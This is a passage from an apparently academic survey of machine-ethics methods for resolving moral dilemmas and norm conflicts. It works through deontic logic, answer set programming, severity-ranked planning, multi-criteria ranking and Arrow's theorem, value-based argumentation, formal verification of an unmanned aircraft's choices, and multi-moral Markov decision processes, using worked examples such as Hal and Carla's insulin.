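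This is the order puzzle. Hansen's own solution chooses the norms first and only afterwards works out which duties they create.

Not everyone shares his intuition in every case with this structure. In Horty's example, a soldier has three superiors. The Captain orders him to turn on the heating, the Major, who outranks the Captain, orders him to keep the window closed, and the Colonel, who outranks both, orders him to open the window whenever the heating is on. Horty concludes that the soldier should turn on the heating and open the window. This is plausible, since no superior has forbidden the heating, and once it is on, the Colonel's order clearly overrides the Major's. But the party story has the same formal structure, and there the corresponding answer is to drink and leave your friend without a driver.

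Hansen's approach looks like the safer default for a robot because it gives up a norm only when the robot cannot obey it along with more important ones. The soldier could have left the heating off, which would have meant disobeying only the Captain, not the Major.

### Sergot's answer set program

Marek Sergot applied conditional norms to the story of Hal and Carla. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) report in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that he objected to using value-based argumentation for the story because he thought it did not work well and did not scale. He instead proposed defeasible conditional imperatives, which are commands that apply under a condition unless other considerations defeat them, and implemented them in answer set programming.

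In answer set programming, a programmer describes a problem with rules and a solver finds every consistent solution. A rule has a head and a body. The head is true if everything in the body is true, where "not p" in the body counts as true if p can safely be assumed false. A rule with an empty body states a fact. A rule with an empty head is a constraint, which forbids the combination in its body. Here is a small program for Hal, written only to illustrate the method:

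```
take  :- not leave.
leave :- not take.
pay   :- take.
```

Hal takes the insulin unless he leaves it, leaves it unless he takes it, and pays if he takes it. To test a candidate solution, the solver assumes that it is correct, uses it to settle every "not", and derives what follows from the rules. If the result matches the candidate, it is an answer set. For the candidate {take, pay}, "not leave" is true and "not take" is false, so the rules yield "take" and "pay", and the candidate passes. The only other candidate that passes is {leave}. The empty set, for example, fails because the rules would then yield all three statements. A constraint saying that Hal must not leave the insulin would eliminate {leave}. Some programs have no answer sets, in which case the designer knows that the requirements are inconsistent.

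The bold and cautious readings carry over, since a designer can ask what is true in some answer set (bold) or in all of them (cautious). Dyoub and colleagues consider this kind of logic a good match for ethics because ethical rules generally allow exceptions. For example, the rule that Hal leaves the insulin unless a life is at stake needs only one "not" to express the exception. If the designer adds the fact that a life is at stake, it no longer follows that Hal leaves the insulin.

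Sergot's complaint about argumentation has some support in the first section, where adding Christie's objection to compulsory payment led to the odd conclusion that Hal should not take the insulin at all. This does not happen with the four norms. If we delete compensation from the list, Hal should still take the insulin under the order beginning with safety, and he still has to pay if Carla cannot otherwise replace it. But Bench-Capon's value labels were designed to prevent the odd conclusion, so it counts only against argumentation without them. Dyoub and colleagues give no measurements comparing the two approaches on larger problems.

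### Norms for after a violation

Hal's compensation norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies once he has violated another norm. Such obligations are common in law and commerce. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) lists contractual duties to inform the other party of a delay, replace defective goods or pay a penalty. An agent whose norms conflict must break some of them, so it needs this kind of norm more than most agents do.

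Standard deontic logic has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations even when there is no dilemma. In an example from van Fraassen (1972), one ought not to steal, but a person who does steal ought to make restitution. Let s be "he steals" and r be "he gives back what he stole". There are two obvious ways to write the duty of restitution, and neither works:

- O(s → r) is too weak. It follows from O¬s by inheritance, but so does O(s → B) for any B. If he ought not to steal, it ought equally to be that if he steals, he burns down the shop.
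- s → Or is too strong. Once he has stolen, it gives Or. But nobody can give back what they never stole, so ¬s implies ¬r, and O¬s therefore gives O¬r. Axiom D does not allow both.

The problem comes from dividing worlds into only ideal and non-ideal ones. The thief's world is already non-ideal and stays non-ideal if he returns the goods, so the division gives him no reason to return them. He needs a ranking with several levels.

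*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* obtains such a ranking by treating each norm as a preference that holds when everything else stays the same. In its example, a town of cat lovers forbids dogs, but a house with a dog must have a fence, and a house without one must not. The first norm makes having no dog better than having a dog, whether or not there is a fence. The other two make a fence better than no fence if there is a dog, and worse if there is not. Together, these preferences put the four possibilities in a single order, from best to worst: no dog and no fence, no dog but a fence, a dog and a fence, a dog and no fence. A resident who refuses to give up the dog can therefore still reach a better outcome by building a fence. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022) make the general point in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* that agents still have to determine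 what to do when some of their obligations have not been met.

### Planning by severity

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, in *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, combine contrary-to-duty obligations with priorities and use them to plan for a whole team. In their scenario, a drone and a helicopter guard a restricted area around a harbour under five norms:

1. The drone must monitor the area.
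2. If the drone is not monitoring it, the helicopter must.
3. If an unauthorised boat appears, someone must intercept it.
4. If nobody intercepts the boat, someone must report it to headquarters.
5. The drone must not reveal its location.

Violations of norms 3 and 4 are the most severe, followed by those of norm 2, then those of norms 1 and 5. To compare situations A and B, Gasparini and colleagues ignore the norms violated in both. A is better than B if B has at least one violation that A does not, and each violation found only in A is less severe than some violation found only in B. Without a severity order, this reduces to van Fraassen's comparison of scores, since A is then better only if its violations are a proper subset of B's.

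Suppose an unauthorised boat has appeared. If the drone intercepts it while the helicopter monitors the area, the team breaks norms 1 and 5. If the drone keeps monitoring and the team reports the boat without intercepting it, the team breaks only norm 3. The drone should intercept, even though this breaks more norms. On the full scale of 15 levels, from best to worst, intercepting the boat is at level 3 and only reporting it is at level 6.

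A planner has to compare whole sequences of events, and it can't do this reliably by treating each level number as a penalty and adding up the penalties. Gasparini and colleagues show why, using a scale of 6 levels and three histories with three steps each. One history passes through levels 1, 6 and 1, another through 4, 4 and 1, and the third through 4, 3 and 3. The totals are 8, 9 and 10, so the history with the worst possible violation has the lowest penalty. Adding penalties also fails for classified documents, where leaking one document at a higher level of classification is supposed to be worse than leaking any number at a lower level. If the penalties are added, enough lower-level leaks will always outweigh the higher-level one.

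Their remedy is a lexicographic order. A situation at level r has a penalty of ε^(Λ−r), where Λ is the worst level and ε is so small that no number of lesser violations can add up to a greater one. A situation at the worst level therefore has a penalty of 1, and one at the next-worst level has a penalty of ε. The three histories now have total penalties of 1 + 2ε⁵, 2ε² + ε⁵ and ε² + 2ε³, which reverses their order. The history with a single visit to level 4 is best, and the one that reaches level 6 is worst.

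The planner then searches for a joint policy, which tells each agent what to do given what it has observed. This matters because the drone and the helicopter see different things, and neither can be sure what the other will do. The planner first makes the worst violations as rare as it can, then moves on to the next level without giving up that improvement. To save time, a "greedy" version stops at the first level where it cannot practically eliminate violations. The planner can also concentrate on the states most likely to lead to severe violations.

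Gasparini and colleagues tested this in a simulated harbour with two or three agents and two or three unauthorised boats. An agent noticed a boat in its area 15% of the time, or 75% of the time if it was monitoring, and attempts to intercept succeeded 80% of the time. With three agents and three boats, the hardest case, the two shortcuts together reduced planning time by 57%, and the resulting policies were not significantly worse. All the versions they compared used the severity levels, so the results do not measure how much better agents behave with those levels than with added penalties.

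The method also assumes that the norms are consistent with one another and conflict only because of circumstances. This holds for the harbour, the bridge and Hal, but not for a soldier ordered both to fight and not to fight. Under a strict lexicographic order, the team should also accept any number of lesser violations, even certain ones, to reduce the chance of the worst violation by one in a million. This may be tolerable in the harbour if the lesser violations are a drone giving away its position, but it is harder to accept if the next level down is a person's death.

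## How can an agent rank options that are each wrong by some standard?

The harbour planner compares outcomes by the norms they violate. Cristani and Burato (2009), in *Approximate solutions of moral dilemmas in multiple agent system*, instead treat a dilemma as an ordinary choice with conflicting criteria, like choosing between a cheap flat and a quiet one. They argue that ordering the available actions is a simple remedy for dilemmas and for the inconsistencies they cause in standard deontic logic. Agents compare actions pair by pair and also have preferences between types of action, and a second-level choice deals with conflicts between criteria. In their abstract, they report an algorithm for making such decisions and conclude from its complexity that the approach is practical.

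An earlier paper of theirs, *Modelling Social Attitudes of Agents* (2007), suggests possible criteria. It covers systems whose rules agents ought to obey but are not forced to. In the simpler of its two schemes, agents differ in how committed they are to the law and to their own interests. The other has three dimensions: commitment to legality, attention to social utility, and interest in personal advantage.

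### One choice, three criteria

The following example is only an illustration and does not come from either paper. A firm's driverless van is carrying insulin to a clinic when it finds the road closed. It can wait until the road reopens tomorrow, which is legal but leaves patients without insulin overnight and costs the firm a late fee. It can hand the insulin to a rival firm's drone, which has no permit for medical cargo. The patients then get their insulin within the hour, but the firm loses the whole payment. Or it can drive through the closed section, which is a serious offence, but the insulin arrives this evening and the firm gets paid in full. Suppose the designer gives each action a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion:

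| Action | Legality | Social utility | Personal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hand over | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Drive through | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Waiting fails the patients and the other two actions break the law, so none of them is beyond reproach.

Under a lexicographic order, the van waits if legality comes first, hands over the insulin if social utility comes first, and drives through if personal advantage comes first. The other two criteria make no difference, because no two actions tie on the first. But if the designer uses a coarser scale that separates only serious offences from everything else, waiting and handing over the insulin tie on legality, and handing it over then ranks higher because of its social utility.

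A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results. With equal weights, the totals are 15 for waiting, 16 for handing over and 17 for driving through, so the van drives through and commits the most serious offence. If legality has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, waiting wins with 7, against 5.6 for handing over and 3.4 for driving through. The scores matter as much as the weights. If the designer had given driving through a 5 for social utility instead of a 7, handing over would have won under equal weights, and it's hard to see what would make either number correct.

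Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab used a weighted sum to score the options of small robots that could intercept a person heading for danger. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that each score combined how close any human was to danger with how close the robot was to danger and to its goal. To verify one of these systems, researchers later replaced the scores with explicit comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it.

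### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A designer who distrusts the numbers might use only the order in which each criterion ranks the actions. A natural rule is to prefer one action to another when most of the criteria do. In the van's case:

- Waiting beats handing over on legality and personal advantage.
- Handing over beats driving through on legality and social utility.
- Driving through beats waiting on social utility and personal advantage.

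Every action ranks below some other action, so none is best. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that the same thing can happen when people vote.

A van that compares two actions and then compares the winner with the third will always reach an answer, but the answer depends on which two it compares first. If it starts with waiting and handing over, waiting wins and then loses to driving through. If it starts with handing over and driving through, handing over wins and then loses to waiting. The order in which a programmer happens to list the actions could therefore determine what the van does.

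The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority rule. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings, but it applies equally to criteria. Take any method that turns the rankings of a finite number of criteria into one overall ranking of three or more options, allowing ties but no cycles. Arrow asked for three further properties:

- The method works whatever the individual rankings are.
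- If every criterion ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- How X and Y compare overall depends only on how each criterion compares X and Y, and other options make no difference.

Every method with all three properties has one criterion that overrides the others. If X ranks above Y on that criterion, X ranks above Y overall. A lexicographic order is one such method.

A dictator is objectionable among voters, but a designer may want one criterion to dictate the ranking, for example if saving lives should always take precedence over money. If no criterion should have that power, the designer has to give up one of the properties or supply more information than rankings. The weighted sum supplies this extra information in the form of scores and a rate of exchange between them.

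Without the third property, the ranking of two actions can depend on whether a third is available, which seems irrelevant. Suppose each criterion gives two points to its favourite action and one to the runner-up. The van's three actions then tie with three points each. If a barrier makes it impossible to drive through, and each criterion gives one point to the better of the remaining two actions, waiting beats handing over by two points to one. The first property is the easiest to relax when the designer knows the domain well. For instance, if legality and social utility always ranked the actions the same way, majority comparison could never produce a cycle.

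### Adding up values in layers

The Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS) orders groups of values lexicographically and adds scores within each group. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) demonstrates it on Hal's choice between taking Carla's insulin and leaving it. The values are Hal's life, Carla's life and property. An action gets 1 for each value it promotes, −1 for each it demotes, and 0 for each it does not affect. Taking the insulin promotes Hal's life and demotes the other two, so it scores (1, −1, −1). Leaving it scores (−1, 1, 1).

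The designer then sorts the values into layers, which Badea calls strata. A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top layer, Carla's in the second and property in the third. Taking the insulin scores higher in the top layer, so the comparison stops there. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top layer and property below. Each action scores 1 − 1 = 0 in the top layer, so property breaks the tie and he leaves the insulin.

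The egalitarian Hal therefore leaves the insulin and dies. Respect for property decides the choice because the scores treat his certain death and the danger to Carla as equally serious, so the two lives cancel exactly. Badea allows finer scores, and these change the answer. If taking the insulin lowers the score for Carla's life by only 0.5, and leaving it raises that score by 0.5, then taking it scores 0.5 in the top layer and leaving it scores −0.5. A designer could also keep the original scores and give one life slightly more weight than the other.

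Badea tested MARS on examples from earlier work and found that it could reproduce the earlier results with a suitable evaluation model, such as one that adds up scores or counts the values an action demotes. This is good evidence that MARS is flexible, but weaker evidence that it gives correct answers, since the evaluation model was chosen to match those results.

### Ranking the values behind arguments

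In value-based argumentation, which the first section introduced, an attack fails against an argument whose value ranks above the attacker's. It succeeds if both arguments rest on the same value. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives a fuller version of Hal's case with six arguments, which have short names here:

| Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: Hal may take the insulin to save his life | life | Compensation, Danger |
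| Compensation: Hal must replace what he takes | property | Poverty |
| Poverty: Hal may take it even if he cannot pay | life | Theft, Limit |
| Theft: need is no defence, even for stealing food | property | Necessity |
| Danger: taking the insulin endangers Carla | life | Compensation |
| Limit: nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | life | Necessity |

Compensation attacks Danger because Carla is safe if Hal replaces the insulin in time.

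Suppose life ranks above property. Danger stands because its only attacker rests on the lower value. Danger defeats Necessity, the only argument that attacks Theft and Limit, so both of those stand. Limit then defeats Poverty, which leaves Compensation with no undefeated attacker.

If property ranks above life, Compensation stands because Poverty, which rests on the lower value, cannot defeat it. Compensation then defeats Necessity and Danger, so Theft and Limit stand again, and Limit again defeats Poverty.

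Compensation, Theft and Limit are therefore accepted under both rankings, while Necessity and Poverty are rejected under both. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it is accepted however the values are ranked. He concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. People who rank life and property differently should still agree on this.

Whether Compensation is objectively acceptable depends on which arguments are in the framework. If Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, Danger no longer applies. Necessity and Poverty are then accepted if life ranks first, so Hal need not pay. If property ranks first, the other three arguments are accepted instead. Bench-Capon is uneasy about this, because ranking life first now seems to let a starving person steal food. He adds an argument that other diabetics may rely on the pharmacist's stock,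 a reply that she has plenty, and a rejoinder that Hal cannot know this. With these additions, Compensation is objectively acceptable again.

The result also depends on giving both lives the same label. Suppose we separate them, as MARS does, labelling Necessity and Poverty with Hal's life, and Danger and Limit with Carla's. If Hal's life ranks first, Carla's second and property third, no attack on Necessity succeeds. Necessity then defeats Theft and Limit, Poverty is accepted, and Compensation is rejected. Hal may take the insulin without paying, as the selfish Hal does in MARS. The agreement between the two original rankings therefore relies on the unstated assumption that Hal's life and Carla's matter equally.

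A strict ranking of values produces exactly one set of accepted arguments unless some cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In the bridge case, if the duty to rescue rests on life and the duty not to push rests on respect for persons, the ranking determines which duty prevails. If both duties rest on life, the ranking can't separate them, and the robot still faces a dilemma, as Sophie does.

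### An aircraft without brakes

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a ranking into the software of an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that its programmers wrote in advance and assume to be ethical. If no plan is available, or the current one isn't working, the agent requests alternatives from a separate route planner. The planner labels each route with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent selects the least bad route.

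The agent compares two routes first by the gravest concern each might violate. If these are equally grave, it counts the violations at that level, and it considers lesser concerns only if the counts are equal. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed into the area on the right. From least to most serious, the concerns are damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3), and hitting a manned aircraft (4).

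| Route | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), a person (3) |
| Straight on | a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. Counting violations would have sent it straight on, since that route puts only one concern at risk.

Such a ranking is easy to enter incorrectly. In the paper's text, a higher number means a graver concern, but the code listing for this scenario numbers the same four concerns in reverse. An agent that applied the text's rule to the listing's numbers would head for the manned aircraft. The agent in the paper turns left instead, so this is probably an inconsistency in presentation, but a similar mistake in a real aircraft could be fatal.

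The method also does not account for how severely a route violates a concern, or how likely the violation is. It treats a scratched wing the same as a wrecked aircraft, and a small risk of damage the same as near-certain damage.

### What model checking proved

Dennis and colleagues chose this design partly so that they could verify it. Model checking explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. It usually works on a simplified model of the system, but *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that researchers can also check the actual program if they can determine all of its possible executions. Agent Java PathFinder, the tool for the aircraft's software, does this. Researchers still use it, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it runs before deployment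 and so does not slow the agent down.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If it does something wrong, it does so because it believes that none of its other options is better. This guarantee is useful because it rules out any programming error that would make the agent disregard its own ranking in the situations the researchers checked.

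The guarantee is relative to the agent's beliefs, however. If the planner fails to notice the person on the right of the runway, the agent may turn right without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also holds if the planner overlooks a safe route, because the agent then does not have that route as an option. In the brake-failure study, the researchers wrote out the possible routes for each scenario by hand instead of building a general planner.

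The guarantee also doesn't establish that the ranking is right. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in order of priority, to decide how to keep a person away from danger. The checker examined every way two or three candidate tasks could compare under the laws. It confirmed that the robot broke the third law, about protecting itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher state that this did not validate the laws against the values of the people affected.

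Researchers test a ranking itself by checking its consequences in particular scenarios. In one, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Harming people ranks as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The possible sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it cannot use the empty field. Such a check can reveal a ranking with unwelcome consequences, but only in scenarios that somebody has thought of and where people agree on the right answer, which they may not in a true dilemma.

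### Tests that can reject every option

A ranking of a finite list of options always has at least one option at the top, even if every option is bad. A permissibility test classifies each option as acceptable or unacceptable, and all of them may fail. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) draws a similar distinction between hard constraints, which an option either satisfies or violates, and soft constraints, which it can satisfy to different degrees.

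HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, is a software library of permissibility tests for robots. The designer describes a situation as a causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, and what causes what. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), HERA represents each ethical principle as one or more logical formulas and uses a model checker to test whether they hold in the causal model. One of its principles comes from Kant and concerns treating people merely as means. Another is the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and governs actions with both good and bad effects. In the version that Dennis and Fisher use, an action is permissible only if it passes five tests:

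- The action is not bad in itself.
- None of its intended consequences is bad.
- At least one intended consequence is good.
- No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
- The total value of the consequences is positive.

One event counts as a means to another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first.

Dennis and Fisher applied this principle to a smart home that can switch on the lights and start an evacuation. There is a fire and it is dark. People can leave only if they can see. Getting them to safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity. If we count everything else as zero, the four options come out as follows:

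| Option | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | people stay in danger | 0 |
| Switch on the lights | people stay in danger | −1 |
| Start an evacuation in the dark | people cannot get out | 0 |
| Switch on the lights and evacuate | people get out | 9 |

Any sensible ranking would put the last option first. But having the lights on has a negative value, and nobody would reach safety without the lights, so the principle forbids this option for using a bad means to a good end. The other three options, including doing nothing, fail because their totals are not positive, so the principle permits none of the four.

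Dennis and Fisher say they had not anticipated the effect of the principle's conditions. They argue that a stakeholder could easily have approved the same model without seeing that it would leave people in a burning house. The original research team could not agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards listing electricity consumption as a separate consequence of having the lights on. It would then be a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it, which seems reasonable because wasting electricity is not what gets people out. However, a designer's choice between two descriptions of the same event can then determine whether people are evacuated.

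The example counts against this model more than against permissibility tests in general, which work well when inaction is acceptable. Dennis and Fisher describe an "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. It blocks any lethal action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. If an action passes, the governor then searches for the combination of weapon, aim and release position that is most likely to hit the target with the least collateral damage. If every attack fails the test, the weapon does not fire, which is usually the cautious choice.

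The burning house and the aircraft without brakes have no such default. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites the work on ranking plans as an alternative to systems that only classify choices as ethical or unethical, because ranking can still find the least bad choice when all of them are unethical. A designer can also combine the two by testing permissibility first and ranking the options only if none passes. The house would then evacuate, and its log would record that the evacuation had failed the test, giving the designer a reason to look for a mistake in the model.

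## How can an agent choose when outcomes are uncertain and moral theories disagree?

The software for the aircraft without brakes treats a remote risk to a person the same as a near-certain one. Hal's decision depends heavily on how likely each outcome is, because he might survive without the insulin, and he might take it and die anyway. He may also accept two moral theories that recommend different actions, one that counts lives and one that forbids theft.

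### Hal's choice as a Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard model of a series of decisions with uncertain results. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A finite version also has a horizon, the number of steps before the problem ends.

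*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker et al., 2025) models the story of Hal and Carla in one-hour steps. Hal's regular delivery arrives in two hours, so the horizon is 2. If he waits, he has a 0.6 probability of dying within the hour, and if he survives, he faces the same choice again. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has a reward of −10.

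A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state at each time. Its value is the total reward it can expect, which we find by working backwards from the horizon. If the policy prescribes action a in state s at time t, then

V(s, t) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)],

where P is the probability of reaching state s′, R is the reward for getting there, and the sum covers every possible s′. Hal has three policies to compare:

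- **Take the insulin at once:** 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.
- **Wait both hours:** the second hour is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6, so the whole policy is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4.
- **Wait an hour, then take it:** 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8.

Taking the insulin at once has the highest value. It also gives Hal a 0.75 chance of living, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if he waits both hours.

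### Why a single reward fits badly

This calculation leaves out the rule against theft. A designer could add a penalty for stealing, but the rule gives no basis for choosing the penalty's size, which would decide the answer. With a penalty of 3, taking the insulin at once scores −8 and still beats waiting, but with a penalty of 4 it scores −9, which is worse than waiting.

Rewards are a problem even within a theory that counts only consequences because, as with added penalties in the harbour, enough injuries eventually outweigh a death. Hansson, whose procedure of hypothetical retrospection came up in the first section, similarly notes that a holiday in Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but no obvious number of apples equals it.

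Making the rule absolute does not work well either. Hansson objects that banning every action with any chance of breaking a rule would be far too restrictive, as Kolker and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper on his procedure. The usual compromise forbids an action only if the probability of a violation exceeds some limit. But somebody has to choose the limit, and if it rises with the benefits of the action, the rule starts to become a complicated form of utilitarianism.

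### Looking back from every outcome

An agent using hypothetical retrospection checks whether a decision would look flawed from any of its possible outcomes, given what the agent knew when making it. Kolker and colleagues call such a flaw negative retrospection rather than regret, because people also regret things they could not have known about.

Hansson did not give a step-by-step method for comparing outcomes, so Kolker and colleagues supplied one in 2023. For each possible outcome of each action, their program creates an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led to that outcome. An argument for action A attacks an argument for action B if, according to some moral theory, the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

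1. Did B's outcome violate the theory when A's outcome did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to violate the theory?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether A's outcome had greater utility and whether A had greater expected utility. Because of the second question, a reasonable gamble isn't faulted just for turning out badly. In the earlier example of a company choosing between drug research and a beauty product, failed research has lower utility than the product, but the product never had greater expected utility, so the argument for the product cannot attack the argument for research.

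For each action, the program then adds up the probabilities of the attacked outcomes. The total is the action's non-acceptability, and the program selects the action with the lowest total.

Kolker and colleagues tried this on an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the library's records show that every other student has borrowed the same book. Recommending it would misuse the other students' data. If the library recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of using it, and using it raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. The student therefore passes with probability 0.54 after a recommendation and 0.3 without one. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

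The program's choice still depends on the values the designer assigns to the outcomes. If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. It does the same if passing counts 1 and discovery counts −1. But if discovery counts −5, the expected utility of recommending falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just under the 0.3 for not recommending, so the program stays silent.

If expected utility is the only theory, the procedure always agrees with maximising expected utility. No argument can attack the action with the highest expected utility, because the answer to the second question is always no. An action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than some outcome of the best action, so it always has some non-acceptability. Retrospection gives a different answer only when the designer adds another theory or a richer account of what matters.

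Adding a rule against misusing data makes that difference in the library example. Every outcome of recommending the book now breaks a rule that staying silent would not, so recommending it has a non-acceptability of 1. Staying silent can be faulted only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the library stays silent.

### The insulin case with two theories

The 2025 paper extends the method from single actions to policies. A Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process has the usual states, actions, probabilities and horizon, but replaces the reward with three components:

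- Moral considerations record what matters, such as the number of deaths or whether anyone broke a law. Each specifies how to combine this information across uncertain outcomes and which results are better.
- Moral theories use the considerations to determine which arguments attack which.
- A ranking puts the theories in order of priority and allows ties.

For Hal, Kolker and colleagues use a utilitarian theory, with −10 for each death, and an absolute theory against stealing. They first give the two theories equal rank. The possible histories, meaning the ways each policy could play out, are as follows:

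| Policy | What happens | Probability | Theory behind the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | none |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | utilitarian |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.6 | utilitarian |
| Take | both live | 0.6 | no stealing |
| Take | only Hal dies | 0.15 | no stealing |
| Take | only Carla dies | 0.15 | no stealing |
| Take | both die | 0.1 | no stealing |

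If Hal waits and dies, a critic can object that taking the insulin had better prospects and could have saved both of them. If he waits and lives, nobody has a complaint. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84. Taking the insulin has a non-acceptability of 1.0 because, whatever happens next, Hal commits a theft he could have avoided. The method selects waiting, even though Hal will probably die.

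The planner discards the policy of waiting an hour and then taking the insulin before this comparison. The absolute theory treats any chance of theft as a violation, so the 60% chance that Hal dies before he can steal doesn't count in the policy's favor. The policy is therefore no better than immediate theft under that theory, and it is worse under the utilitarian one. Under a theory that took the probability of theft into account, the policy would stay in the comparison but still lose to waiting, because a critic can fault Hal whether he dies in the first hour or goes on to steal.

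### Is the preference for waiting a defect?

Non-acceptability measures how likely it is that someone could justly fault the decision, not how much harm the decision causes. Hal is certain to steal if he takes the insulin, but if he waits, he might do nothing that anyone could fault. A defender could add that the designer chose to rank the theories equally, and that anyone who thinks life matters more than property can rank the utilitarian theory first.

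An attack counts the same however much is at stake. A death and a theft each make an outcome equally indefensible. If Hal had only a 1% chance of surviving until the delivery, waiting would score 0.99 and still win. It would also win if a thousand people needed the insulin, as long as there was some small chance that they would all survive without it. When an action is certain to break an absolute rule, ranking the theories equally gives that rule almost a veto. A designer who is unsure between the two theories probably does not intend this.

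Ranking the theories removes the original veto but gives the higher-ranked theory a new one, because a lower-ranked theory cannot attack a policy that a higher-ranked theory prefers. Taking the insulin has a non-acceptability of 0 if the utilitarian theory comes first, and waiting does if the rule against stealing comes first. The higher-ranked theory prevails even when its preference is slight, so a ranking cannot express the common view that saving a life justifies a theft but a slightly better chance of passing a test does not.

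The paper is also somewhat ambiguous about how to count attacks. Its figure counts each history's probability once, which gives taking the insulin a score of 1.0. The printed formula multiplies each probability by the number of attacks, which gives 3.0 because all three histories of waiting attack every history of taking. Waiting scores better either way, but under the formula a designer could change a score by dividing one outcome into two.

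### The planner and its tests

The planner first searches for policies that no alternative dominates, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. To save time, it starts from rough estimates of how well each state could turn out and explores only the promising states. It then generates the arguments for the remaining policies and selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

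An extended version handles agents that also have ordinary goals and costs. Without a limit on cost, a program that manages a firm's investments might keep donating to charity until the firm went bankrupt. Kolker and colleagues therefore set a budget for the policy's expected cost. Because policies can depend on time, the program can donate for a while and then return to its main task.

The planner's tests use a longer version of Hal's story. The delivery is 200 minutes away, each step lasts 10 minutes, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and having to wait. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step without her insulin. Hal can leave her a large payment, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost, or a small one, which has a 0.1 chance. The tests replace the single utilitarian theory with one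 theory for Hal's welfare and another for Carla's.

| Theories | Selected policy | Non-acceptability | Run time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing without compensation | steal, leave the large payment | 0.147 | 57.7 |

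Here Hal steals even when the ban has equal rank, the opposite of the result in the two-hour version. The likely reason is that the ban is violated only in histories where Hal gets as far as stealing. To get there, he has to survive a step, avoid capture and survive another step, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Adding the ban raises non-acceptability by exactly this amount, from 0.109 to 0.237. The ban therefore counts for less when the theft is likely to fail, but a high chance of failure seems an odd reason to steal.

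The compensation rule fits the same explanation. It adds 0.038, which is 30% of 0.128, and the large payment has a 30% chance of falling short.

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the original 0.109 comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. This is unlikely because, in their second question, no other policy gave Hal better prospects. The figure more likely comes from Carla's death, which has a probability of about 0.11 if her expected utility of −1.10 reflects a utility of −10 for dying.

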